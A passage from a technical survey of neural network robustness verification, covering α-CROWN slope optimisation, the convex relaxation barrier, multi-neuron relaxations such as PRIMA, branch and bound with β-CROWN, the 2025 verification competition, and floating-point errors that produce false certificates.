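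The proof for the running network failed for this reason after a shift of 0.01 in x3 and x4, which made DeepPoly use slope 1 for x5, x6 and x9. Let x5 and x6 share a slope λ, and let κ be the slope for x9. Backsubstitution gives

x13 = x9 + 1 ≥ κ·x7 + 1 ≥ κ·λ·(x3 + x4) + 1 = κ·λ·(2·x1 + 0.02) + 1 ≥ 1 - 1.98·κ·λ.

With both slopes at 1, this is the earlier bound of -0.98. Setting either slope to 0 gives the exact minimum of 1. Such losses add up in deep networks. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that poorly chosen slopes loosen the bounds of the next layers, which then need looser relaxations too.

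### How α-CROWN searches for slopes

Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, had already used optimisation to tighten CROWN's bounds. The version that became standard comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*. Later papers call it α-CROWN, after the letter α that stands for the list of all slopes. It works as follows:

1. Start with slopes from a quick rule such as DeepPoly's.
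2. Backsubstitute from the margin to the inputs. The result is a lower bound L(x, α) that is linear in the input x.
3. Minimise L(x, α) over the ball with the same formula as Fast-Lin.
4. Compute how this minimum changes with each slope, and move every slope a little in the direction that raises it. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearer end.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bound is positive or stops improving.

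The method therefore looks for

max over α of (min over x in the ball of L(x, α)), with every slope in [0, 1].

The method needs a maximum over α in this formula, as in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), but Xu and colleagues print a minimum.

In the shifted running network, the derivative of the bound with respect to each of κ and λ is -1.98 at the start. A single step of size 0.2 lowers both slopes to about 0.6 and raises the bound from -0.98 to 0.28, which is enough for a proof.

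Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, because the formula above multiplies the slopes of successive layers together, and such functions can have several local optima. The bounds are still sound, since any slopes between 0 and 1 give valid lower lines. The analyser can therefore stop after any step and keep the best bound found so far.

Optimising the slopes takes extra computing time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no optimisation steps and slopes of 0 or 1, and reports that each optimisation step requires one full backward pass. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound on each problem. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

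### What the better slopes gained

Xu and colleagues tested the slopes inside a complete verifier, which splits unstable ReLUs into cases and bounds each one. Given a CIFAR-10 image and one wrong label, the verifier had to prove that no input in the ball receives that label. The three networks had between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs, and the time limit was an hour. The table compares the verifier's results with fixed and optimised slopes.

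| Problems | Average time, fixed slopes | Average time, optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 587 s | 12 s |
| Base network, medium | 1,470 s | 42 s |
| Base network, hard | 3,013 s | 634 s |
| Wide network | 3,457 s | 375 s |
| Deep network | 2,999 s | 82 s |

Optimising the slopes made the verifier between 5 and 50 times faster. In the last three rows, the average times with fixed slopes are close to the one-hour limit, so many of those runs probably timed out and the true speedups may be larger. With fixed slopes, the verifier was slightly slower than an older one that solved linear programs on a CPU.

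*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) also reports that optimising the relaxations led to significantly more proofs, with a larger gain on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Its method, SLiR, verified more instances than α-CROWN, even for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which α-CROWN has a specially designed relaxation. However, SLiR took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on MNIST for all but one activation function. The paper still calls α-CROWN the leading method of its type. α,β-CROWN, which builds on α-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025.

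### The triangle relaxation

Better slopes can only help up to a point, and a linear program determines where that point is. DeepPoly drops one of the two lower sides of the ReLU triangle to keep backsubstitution manageable. A linear program can keep both, because it doesn't substitute anything. It has one variable for every neuron and the following constraints:

- Each input stays within its range.
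- Each affine step holds as an equation.
- Each stable ReLU satisfies y = x or y = 0.
- Each unstable ReLU satisfies the three inequalities of its triangle, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u·(x - l)/(u - l).

A solver then finds the exact minimum of the margin subject to all these constraints. If this minimum is positive, the network is certified.

The slopes of α-CROWN are closely related to this program. One way to prove a lower bound in a linear program is to multiply the constraints by non-negative numbers and add them up. For positive c, adding a times y ≥ x to b times y ≥ 0, where a + b = c, gives c·y ≥ a·x. Dividing by c gives DeepPoly's lower line with slope λ = a/c. A slope between 0 and 1 therefore mixes the two lower sides of the triangle. In the example y - 0.5·x, weighting the two sides equally gives y ≥ 0.5·x and hence the exact minimum.

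By the duality theorem of linear programming, some such combination of constraints gives a bound equal to the program's minimum. Backsubstitution with the best slopes therefore gives the same bound as the triangle program, provided both use the same l and u for every ReLU. Xu and colleagues credit this result to Salman and colleagues.

The proviso matters because α-CROWN can adjust l and u. Slopes in early layers affect the computed input ranges of later ReLUs, and a narrower range gives a smaller triangle. A linear program can't adjust these ranges while it runs, because treating l and u as variables would make its constraints nonlinear. Xu and colleagues show an example in which a linear program with ranges from unoptimised slopes gives a much tighter bound than α-CROWN does at first, but α-CROWN's bound soon becomes the tighter of the two. A new linear program built with the improved ranges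 gave a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

### Why separate relaxations cannot beat the triangle

Salman and colleagues proved that no analyser in a large class can be more precise than the triangle program. The class includes methods that replace each ReLU by a convex set, such as interval analysis, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. Every convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u also contains the triangle. These methods therefore allow every point that the triangle program allows, so their minimum can't be higher.

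The same limit applies to verifiers that keep the exact equation y = ReLU(x) but move it into the objective as a penalty, multiplied by a number the verifier chooses. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but Salman and colleagues proved that the best such bound equals the minimum of the triangle program. Once the multipliers are fixed, the verifier minimises a linear expression in x and y over the graph of the ReLU, and a linear expression has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with non-overlapping windows, each with its own convex hull in place of the triangle.

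All of these comparisons assume the same l and u. The strongest analysis in the class therefore solves linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before it solves one for the margin. α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds than this analysis. Both start with exact ranges in the first layer. Whenever the linear programs' ranges are at least as narrow as α-CROWN's, their triangles are no larger, so their ranges in the next layer are also at least as narrow.

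### The limit on the running network

DeepPoly's upper bound on x7 was 3 instead of the true maximum of 2, because its upper lines allow x5 = x6 = 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. These lines are also the upper sides of the triangles, so the triangle program allows x7 = 3 too.

No choice of slope can fix this, since every valid upper line lies on or above the upper side of the triangle. The network in the running example is still certified because the proof needs only a lower bound on x7. But another network with the same first layers might always give the correct class a score of 2.5 and a rival class the score x7. Its true margin would be at least 0.5, but an analyser limited by the triangle can't prove a lower bound above -0.5.

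The false point with x1 = 1 and x7 = 3 appears because the analyser relaxes the two ReLUs separately. Convexity alone would not produce it, since the convex hull of all real executions gives exact bounds on every linear expression and excludes this point. Every point in the hull is an average of executions, and because no input exceeds 1, the average can have x1 = 1 only if all of them do. In those executions x3 and x4 are never negative, so x7 = x3 + x4 = 2.

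Relaxing each ReLU separately here means relating its output only to the sum that enters it, as the triangle does. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax each ReLU over all the variables in that sum and get significantly stronger results. For instance, the bounds x5 ≤ 1 + x2 and x6 ≤ 1 - x2 hold on the whole square and add up to x7 ≤ 2, but neither follows from a triangle.

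### Measuring the gap

Salman and colleagues measured how much the theoretical limit matters in practice. They ran the strongest version of the analysis, with linear programs for every neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They solved about 100 million linear programs, using more than 22 years of processor time.

The first experiment bounded the adversarial error of five small MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. PGD attacks gave lower bounds, and an exact solver, limited to one hour per image, tightened both the lower and upper bounds. The last column of the table shows results from Wong and Kolter's procedure, which uses fixed slopes.

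| Training | ε | Lower limit from PGD | Error according to the exact solver | Upper limit, linear programs for all neurons | Upper limit, fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
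| Certified | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The difference between the last two columns is the most that slope optimisation alone could have gained over this procedure, about 10 percentage points in the third row. The exact solver proved at least another 27% of the test images robust, and no analyser in the class can certify those, whatever slopes it chooses. The large speedups that Xu and colleagues reported don't contradict this, because their verifier also splits cases.

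The gap is much smaller for networks with certified training, because that training has already made them easy to relax. It almost disappears in the last row, though that network misclassifies 39% of the unperturbed images. Salman and colleagues therefore say that the barrier need not prevent progress in certified training.

The study also tested a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. At ε = 0.1, the best upper bound the linear programs could prove on its error was 60.14%. Tjeng and colleagues appear to have examined the same network, since the attack and exact-solver figures match in both papers, and they list an earlier certificate with a bound of 34.77%. No method subject to the barrier could have proved a bound that low.

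The second experiment used larger networks, most of them convolutional, and searched for the largest radius each method could certify on only ten images per dataset. On a small convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, the average certified radius was 0.0150 with fixed slopes, 0.0163 with a linear program for the margin only, and 0.0189 with linear programs for every neuron. The smallest successful attacks had an average radius of 0.0527. More than half of the improvement came from better ranges for the hidden neurons, which fits the explanation of how α-CROWN outperforms a single linear program.

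Across the MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the average attack radius was 1.6 to 4.9 times the best certified radius. With certified training the ratio was 1.3 to 1.5, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.4 to 2.4. These ratios somewhat overstate how loose the analysis is, since a better attack might succeed at a smaller radius. The comparison with the exact solver in the first experiment is better evidence, but it covers only small networks.

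### Functions that no network can express exactly

An analyser can bound one network more tightly than another that computes the same function, as in the earlier DeepPoly example. So it might be possible to avoid the barrier by finding, for each function, a network on which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) examined when this works. They call an analysis precise for a network if it returns the exact output range on every box of inputs. They consider functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which include every function a ReLU network can compute.

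Given the right network, interval analysis can be precise for every monotone function of one input, but not for every convex one. The triangle relaxation and DeepPoly can be precise for all convex functions too, even if DeepPoly always uses the same slope. Whether either can be precise for every function of one input was still open.

Tighter relaxations are also precise for more of the networks that compute a given function. For example, the absolute value of x is both ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) and -x + 2·ReLU(x). On [-1, 1], DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0 for the first network but only -1 for the second. The triangle relaxation is exact for both. In general, a convex function with n linear pieces has n - 1 kinks, and a one-layer network can produce each kink with a ReLU that is active either to its left or to its right. The triangle relaxation is precise for all 2^(n-1)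 combinations, while DeepPoly with slope 0 is precise for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks if researchers solved the optimisation problems behind the paradox of certified training.

With two inputs, even a very simple function defeats the triangle. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a form that the triangle analyses precisely. The obvious network is y + ReLU(x - y). On the unit square, x - y lies in [-1, 1], so the triangle's upper side gives

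y + ReLU(x - y) ≤ y + 0.5·(x - y) + 0.5 = 0.5·(x + y) + 0.5.

At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

The proof reduces every other network to this one. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Somewhere on the diagonal x = y there is consequently a point with a small box around it in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside that box, Baader and colleagues replace the whole network, layer by layer, with one that has a single ReLU, and show that no replacement makes the triangle analysis looser. The simplified network has the form

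b + w1·x + w2·y + a·ReLU(x - y),

and since it must still compute max(x, y), it has to be y + ReLU(x - y). The triangle is not exact for this network, so it can't have been exact for the original.

The result is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases when either input grows, so its exact maximum over a box is its value at the upper corner. The result also applies to every weaker single-neuron relaxation, including DeepPoly's with any choice of slopes. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), relaxing several neurons together can be exact for the maximum if the network has a suitable form.

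Baader and colleagues conclude that relaxations of single neurons "severely limit expressivity" and that training might need more precise methods. The theorem implies less than this for trained networks. It concerns exact ranges on every box, but a certificate needs only a positive margin on the boxes around particular inputs. For example, an upper bound of 1.5 proves that the maximum stays below 2, even if the true maximum is lower than 1.5. The error may also be tiny, since the theorem only guarantees that there is one on some box. For y + ReLU(x - y) on a square with its lower-left corner on the line x = y, the error in the upper bound is half the side length, so it shrinks with the box.

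By a 2019 theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev, interval analysis is almost exact for some network that closely approximates max(x, y). The triangle is at least as tight, so it bounds that network almost exactly too. Suitable networks for this function therefore exist for any positive error, however small, even though none exists when exactness is required.

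## Joint relaxations and case splitting

The triangle relaxation allows x7 = 3 in the running network because it bounds x5 and x6 separately. Verifiers can exclude such unreachable values by relaxing several ReLUs together, which adds constraints to each layer, or by splitting the inputs into cases where more of the ReLUs are linear, which multiplies the number of analyses.

### One constraint for two ReLUs

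The inputs of the first two ReLUs, x3 and x4, fill the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2. For any ReLU with input x and output y, 2·y - x equals |x|, because it is x when x is positive and -x when x is negative. The diamond therefore gives a linear constraint on four variables:

2·x5 + 2·x6 - x3 - x4 ≤ 2.

The two triangles only give 2·x5 - x3 ≤ 2 and 2·x6 - x4 ≤ 2, which limit the same sum to 4. Since x3 + x4 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, the joint constraint implies the exact bound x5 + x6 ≤ 2, so x7 can't be 3.

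Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, derived this constraint in 2019 as an example of a general method, k-ReLU. Their verifier, kPoly, first tries DeepPoly alone. If the proof fails, kPoly processes a layer as follows:

1. Divide the unstable ReLUs into groups of k, placing those with the largest triangles together.
2. For each group, use DeepPoly to bound every sum of the ReLU inputs with coefficients -1, 0 or 1. Leaving out the sum with only zeros, there are 3^k - 1 of these. For k = 2 they give the four sides of a box and four diagonal sides like those of the diamond.
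3. Split the resulting region into 2^k parts, one for each combination of signs. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each part.
4. Compute the convex hull of these parts in the space of the group's inputs and outputs, and add its constraints to a linear program for the network.

Computing the convex hull is the slow step, since its running time can grow exponentially with k. kPoly therefore computes the hull directly only for groups of two or three. For a group of five, it combines the constraints from all ten subgroups of three.

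On a deep MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, the box around the ten output scores had a volume of 4.5·10^14 with triangle relaxations and 3.0·10^5 with joint relaxations of groups of three neurons. This reduction is equivalent to narrowing the range of each score by a factor of about eight on average.

Singh and colleagues also tested kPoly on the first 100 images with a small convolutional MNIST network. It proved 20 robust with triangle relaxations and 35 with joint constraints. It still proved 34 when neurons were grouped at random, so in this test it mattered little which neurons shared a group.

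### PRIMA and its approximate hulls

In k-ReLU's basic scheme, each neuron belongs to one group, which misses dependencies between groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lets the groups overlap. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, too many to use, so PRIMA divides the layer into smaller sets and selects groups within each set, limiting how many neurons any two groups share.

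Even so, PRIMA needs a faster way to compute hulls. It adds the ReLU outputs one at a time, as the running network shows:

1. Split the diamond by the sign of x3, and split each half by the sign of x4.
2. In each quarter, x6 is either x4 or 0. Add x6 and merge the quarters that have the same sign of x3. This gives 2·x6 - x4 ≤ 2 - x3 where x3 ≥ 0, and 2·x6 - x4 ≤ 2 + x3 where x3 ≤ 0.
3. Add x5, which is x3 in the first half and 0 in the second. In both halves the inequality then implies 2·x5 + 2·x6 - x3 - x4 ≤ 2, so this constraint remains valid when PRIMA merges them.

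The first merges take place in three dimensions, and only the last merge takes place in four. Merging all the parts at once would require four dimensions throughout.

PRIMA also approximates the merging step. A polytope can be described by its corners or by its inequalities, and converting one description into the other can take exponential time. PRIMA works with the dual polytope, where corners and inequalities exchange roles and merging becomes intersection. It finds only some corners of this intersection, which makes the dual polytope too small and the original polytope too large, so the result is still sound. The result is exact in up to three dimensions.

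For a group of four ReLUs, computing the exact convex hull took several minutes, while PRIMA's method took less than 50 milliseconds. This speed also makes joint constraints practical for sigmoid and tanh. PRIMA splits the range of each sigmoid or tanh neuron in two and applies DeepPoly's linear bounds to the function on each part.

### Gains over DeepPoly

Müller and colleagues used networks from the k-ReLU experiments, so the results are easy to compare. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each verifier proved robust. "5 × 100" means five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the last column gives an upper limit on the number of robust images.

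| Network and training | ε | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100, ordinary | 0.026 | 960 | 160 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| MNIST 8 × 100, ordinary | 0.026 | 947 | 182 | 369 | 428 | 820 |
| MNIST 5 × 200, ordinary | 0.015 | 972 | 292 | 574 | 690 | 901 |
| MNIST 8 × 200, ordinary | 0.015 | 950 | 259 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 711 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
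| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, PGD | 2/255 | 630 | 359 | 399 | 446 | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 421 | 459 | 483 | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, certified | 8/255 | 290 | 243 | 245 | 249 | 290 |

On the four networks with ordinary training, PRIMA proved more than twice as many images robust as DeepPoly, but it left between 211 and 392 images undecided. It took between 159 and 395 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took less than one. Joint constraints account for only part of the gain, because kPoly and PRIMA also use solvers to narrow the input ranges of ReLUs in fully connected networks.

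The fifth row gives reason to doubt an earlier comparison. DeepPoly proved 77% of the correctly classified images robust on this ConvBig, but only 43% on the network of the same name in the original DeepPoly paper, at the same radius. The two networks must therefore have different weights, so the high proof rates here are weak evidence of how many images were truly robust on the older network.

PRIMA's gains over DeepPoly were similarly large on tanh and sigmoid networks. On a nine-layer tanh network, PRIMA proved 52 of 98 images robust and DeepPoly proved 18, but PRIMA took 183 seconds on average and DeepPoly took 0.4. On a six-layer sigmoid network with 200 neurons per layer, PRIMA proved 73 of 99 images robust and DeepPoly proved 43.

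PRIMA also analyzed a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. For perturbations of 2/255, the certified range of angles was 16.5 degrees wide on average with PRIMA and 19.6 degrees with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors.

### Using solvers to narrow the ranges

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduces RefineZono, which tightens the input ranges of ReLUs without using joint constraints. It stores a zonotope expression and a separate interval for each neuron. After an affine step, it can use a solver to find the smallest and largest values the neuron can take, given the constraints of all earlier layers. It uses exact mixed-integer programs in early layers, then faster linear programs with the triangle relaxation, and can rely on the zonotope alone in the remaining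 layers.

On the running network, a mixed-integer program bounds x7 to [0, 2], while DeepZ gave [-1, 3]. With the tighter range, the next ReLU is stable and needs no relaxation.

RefineZono keeps the computation manageable with a time limit, which is safe because a mixed-integer solver that stops early still returns valid bounds. It ranks neurons higher if they have wide ranges and large outgoing weights. It refines the highest-ranked neurons first, then uses their average solving time to set the limit for the next batch.

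Singh and colleagues report that RefineZono took 14 minutes to verify images on a 9 × 200 network for which the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues didn't finish within several days. In the k-ReLU experiments, RefineZono proved 312 images robust on the first network in the table, nearly twice as many as DeepPoly. But on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig, it proved 648 images robust compared with DeepPoly's 711, and took over ten times as long. The lower count is probably due to RefineZono's reliance on DeepZ's zonotopes, since DeepPoly is usually tighter at large radii.

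### Branch and bound

Narrower ranges leave some ReLUs unstable, and branch and bound deals with these by splitting them into cases. To prove that a margin is positive, it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current case, starting with the whole input region.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU with input z and create two new cases, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each.
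4. Repeat for every open case. The proof is complete when none remain.

Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU, the network is linear on that case. If the bound is still negative, computing the exact minimum subject to the case's conditions shows whether a counterexample exists, which makes the method complete.

The earlier example network gives the correct class a score of 2.5 and a rival class the score x7. The triangle relaxation can't prove a margin above -0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. The table shows how splitting improves this bound.

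| Case | Upper expression for x7 | Bound on x7 | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | -0.5 |
| x3 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 - 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| x3 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | -0.5 |
| x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Splitting on x3 alone leaves the overall bound on x7 at 3, because x6 is still relaxed where x3 ≥ 0. Splitting that case on x4 lowers the bound to 2. The case x3 ≤ 0 needs no further split, so the proof has three final cases instead of four.

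### Adding split conditions to linear bounds

Backsubstitution has a weakness in these cases. It minimises a linear expression over the whole input region, including inputs that violate the case's conditions. In the original running network, take the case x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0. DeepPoly has already shown that x7 is never negative, so x9 = x7 and the margin is

x13 = x3 + x4 + 1 = 2·x1 + 1.

Its minimum over the whole square is -1, at x1 = -1, but no input with x1 = -1 satisfies both conditions. If the analysis ignores the conditions, splitting gives a lower bound of -1, which is worse than the bound of 1 that DeepPoly gets without splitting.

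β-CROWN, from 2021, corrects this by multiplying each condition by a non-negative number β and subtracting it from the expression. Wherever x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0,

x13 ≥ 2·x1 + 1 - β3·x3 - β4·x4,

since the subtracted terms are never negative there. With β3 = β4 = 1, the right-hand side is 2·x1 + 1 - (x1 + x2) - (x1 - x2) = 1, the exact minimum for this case.

For a condition z ≤ 0, the verifier adds β·z instead. If the neuron is in a deeper layer, the verifier adds the term when backsubstitution reaches that layer, then continues towards the inputs. Gradient ascent adjusts β together with the α-CROWN slopes. As with the slopes, the verifier can stop at any step, because any non-negative β gives a sound bound. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

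Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN at limited running times, since a complete verifier could eventually settle every image. On one CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA proved 57 of 100 images robust in an average of 88 seconds, while β-CROWN proved 43 in 220 seconds. On a larger network, β-CROWN proved 46 and PRIMA 43, in about the same time. β-CROWN also proved more on ConvSmall and on the CIFAR-10 ConvBig, so neither approach was clearly better. The results reflect differences in hardware as well as method, because PRIMA solved its linear programs on a CPU.

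Joint constraints can enter linear bounds in the same way as split conditions. A linear inequality that holds for every real execution but excludes false points is a cutting plane, and the constraint on x3 to x6 is one. For an upper bound on x7, multiply it by 0.5 and add the slack:

x7 ≤ x5 + x6 + 0.5·(2 + x3 + x4 - 2·x5 - 2·x6) = 1 + 0.5·(x3 + x4) = 1 + x1 ≤ 2.

One pass of backsubstitution now gives the exact bound without splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes through two extensions, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. MN-BaB (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) also uses multi-neuron constraints in branch and bound.

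### Why complete verifiers can still take exponential time

With n unstable ReLUs, branch and bound may need up to 2^n cases. It often needs far fewer, but the problem is NP-complete, so no complete method is likely to be fast on every network.

The running network can be extended to show how the number of sign combinations grows exponentially. The extended network has n copies of the original's first layers, each with its own two inputs. The rival's score is the sum of the n values of x7, and the correct class always scores 2n + 0.5. The true margin is never below 0.5. For inputs where at least one of x3 and x4 is positive in every copy, each copy has three possible sign patterns, which makes 3^n combinations.

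With triangle relaxations, a case containing any of these combinations closes only if the bound on x7 is 2 in every copy. By the table of cases above, each copy must then have x3 ≤ 0, x4 ≤ 0 or both signs fixed, and such a case contains only one of the combinations. Branch and bound therefore needs at least 3^n final cases, or about 3.5 billion for 20 copies. With one joint constraint per copy, the proof needs no splits.

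### What joint relaxations can make exact

Since joint constraints can save so many splits, enough of them might seem to make splitting unnecessary. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that they don't. Consider a network with inputs in [-1, 1] whose first layers compute

u1 = ReLU(-x1 - 1.5·x2 - 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(-x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.5).

The remaining layers compute |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|. The input (-1, -1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and (-1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. But every pair the network can produce either has u1 + u2 ≤ 1 or lies on one of the axes, so the true minimum output is 1.

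A verifier fails on this example even if it computes the best convex relaxation of each layer, taking all the layer's neurons together, because constraints on later layers can't remove the point (1, 1) from the earlier set. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together helps only partly. If the relaxation covers the whole network, its bounds are exact by definition. But if it covers any fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, the error returns when enough layers that pass their values on unchanged are added to separate the two halves of a network like the one above. The theorem also holds for sigmoid and tanh.

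The paper proves that, for any fixed convex polytope of inputs, any network can be rewritten so that it computes the same outputs on that polytope and the best layer-by-layer relaxation returns their exact range. The proof appends layers that clip the output to its true range. This can't serve as a verification method, because building those layers requires already knowing that range.

Clipping doesn't distinguish joint relaxations from simpler ones either, at least on a single fixed region. The network 1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(y + ReLU(x - y))) computes max(x, y) on the unit square, and even interval analysis gives its exact output range, [0, 1]. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues, which concerns exact ranges on every box.

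For the network y + ReLU(x - y) on the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. A relaxation that relates the ReLU's output c to both x - y and y includes the constraint c ≤ 1 - y, which gives the exact bound y + c ≤ 1. This relaxation is also exact on every smaller box inside the square, because the network's output is linear in variables whose convex hull the relaxation captures. k-ReLU still gives 1.5, since it groups only unstable ReLUs and this network has just one.

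Within branch and bound, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation to find exact ranges, and sometimes it needs exponentially fewer. This comparison assumes that the single-neuron verifier keeps splitting until every ReLU is stable. A robustness proof can stop sooner, once every margin is positive, so the saving in practice may be smaller. Joint relaxations also take longer to compute for each case. The paper recommends research on combining joint relaxations with branch and bound. It also states that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, but MN-BaB is an exception.

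### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues describe 16 regular benchmarks and 9 in an extended track. The tasks included image classification, aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection and controller stability. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

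Each task combines a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours, for instance 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It earns nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

| Place | Tool | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | optimised linear bounds with branch and bound and cutting planes |
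| 2 | NeuralSAT | clause learning from logic solvers, combined with abstraction |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, with splits on inputs or ReLUs |
| 4 | CORA | zonotopes on graphics processors, with splits on inputs and neurons |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, which are like zonotopes with linear constraints on the noise variables |
| 6 | nnenum | star sets, with zonotopes and DeepPoly-style bounds as faster approximations |
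| 7 | SobolBox | sampling and local search, without sound proofs |

On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others are scored relative to it, so a tool could score 100 while leaving most tasks unsolved.

DeepPoly-style bounds are the core of the winning tool, and they also help determine which tasks are included in benchmarks. For a benchmark of small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a CROWN-like method could verify easily or that PGD could attack successfully. For each of two networks, the team kept 100 of the remaining images, with a perturbation radius of 1/255 and a time limit of 100 seconds per image.

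The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN also introduced the method from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues), which uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a case and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that the method more than halved both the problem size and the running time on one set of control problems. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

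When two tools disagree in the competition, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers run the network on that input with a standard program and accept the violation only if it occurs in that run.

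## Rounding errors, proofs of soundness and large networks

Most robustness proofs describe an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The software that the competition's organisers use to rerun counterexamples rounds the result of nearly every addition and multiplication. If the rounding errors are large enough, a network with a correct robustness proof can still misclassify an input inside the certified ball.

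The common float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Serre, Müller and colleagues, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, give an example of the resulting rounding error. Both 1 and 2^-24 fit the format, but their sum doesn't and rounds to 1. The expression 2^-24 + 1 - 1 therefore gives 0 when a computer works from left to right, and 2^-24 when it does the subtraction first.

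### A proof that fails when the network runs

A small change to the running network is enough to produce a false certificate. Let B = 2^25, add B to x7, and subtract it again in x11:

x7 = x5 + x6 + B and x11 = x9 + x10 - B + 1.

In real arithmetic the two constants cancel, so the margin remains x5 + x6 + 1. This is at least 1, so DeepPoly's earlier proof still applies.

Float32 numbers just above 2^25 are 4 apart. At the input x1 = x2 = 0.75, x5 is 1.5 and x6 is 0, so x10 is 1.5. The exact value of x7 is 2^25 + 1.5, which rounds to 2^25, and adding x10 rounds to 2^25 again. Subtracting B and adding 1 leaves x11 = 1, while x12 = 1.5. The computed margin is therefore -0.5 instead of the true 2.5, and the network outputs class 2.

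Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding errors occur both when the network runs and when the verifier computes its bounds. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier eliminates only the errors in the bounds computation.

### False certificates for real verifiers

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that attackers can systematically exploit floating-point errors in verifiers. For a complete verifier, Jia and Rinard took a trained network and searched for inputs that violated the robustness the verifier had certified. For an incomplete verifier, they constructed a network whose architecture and weights made the verifier return a wrong result.

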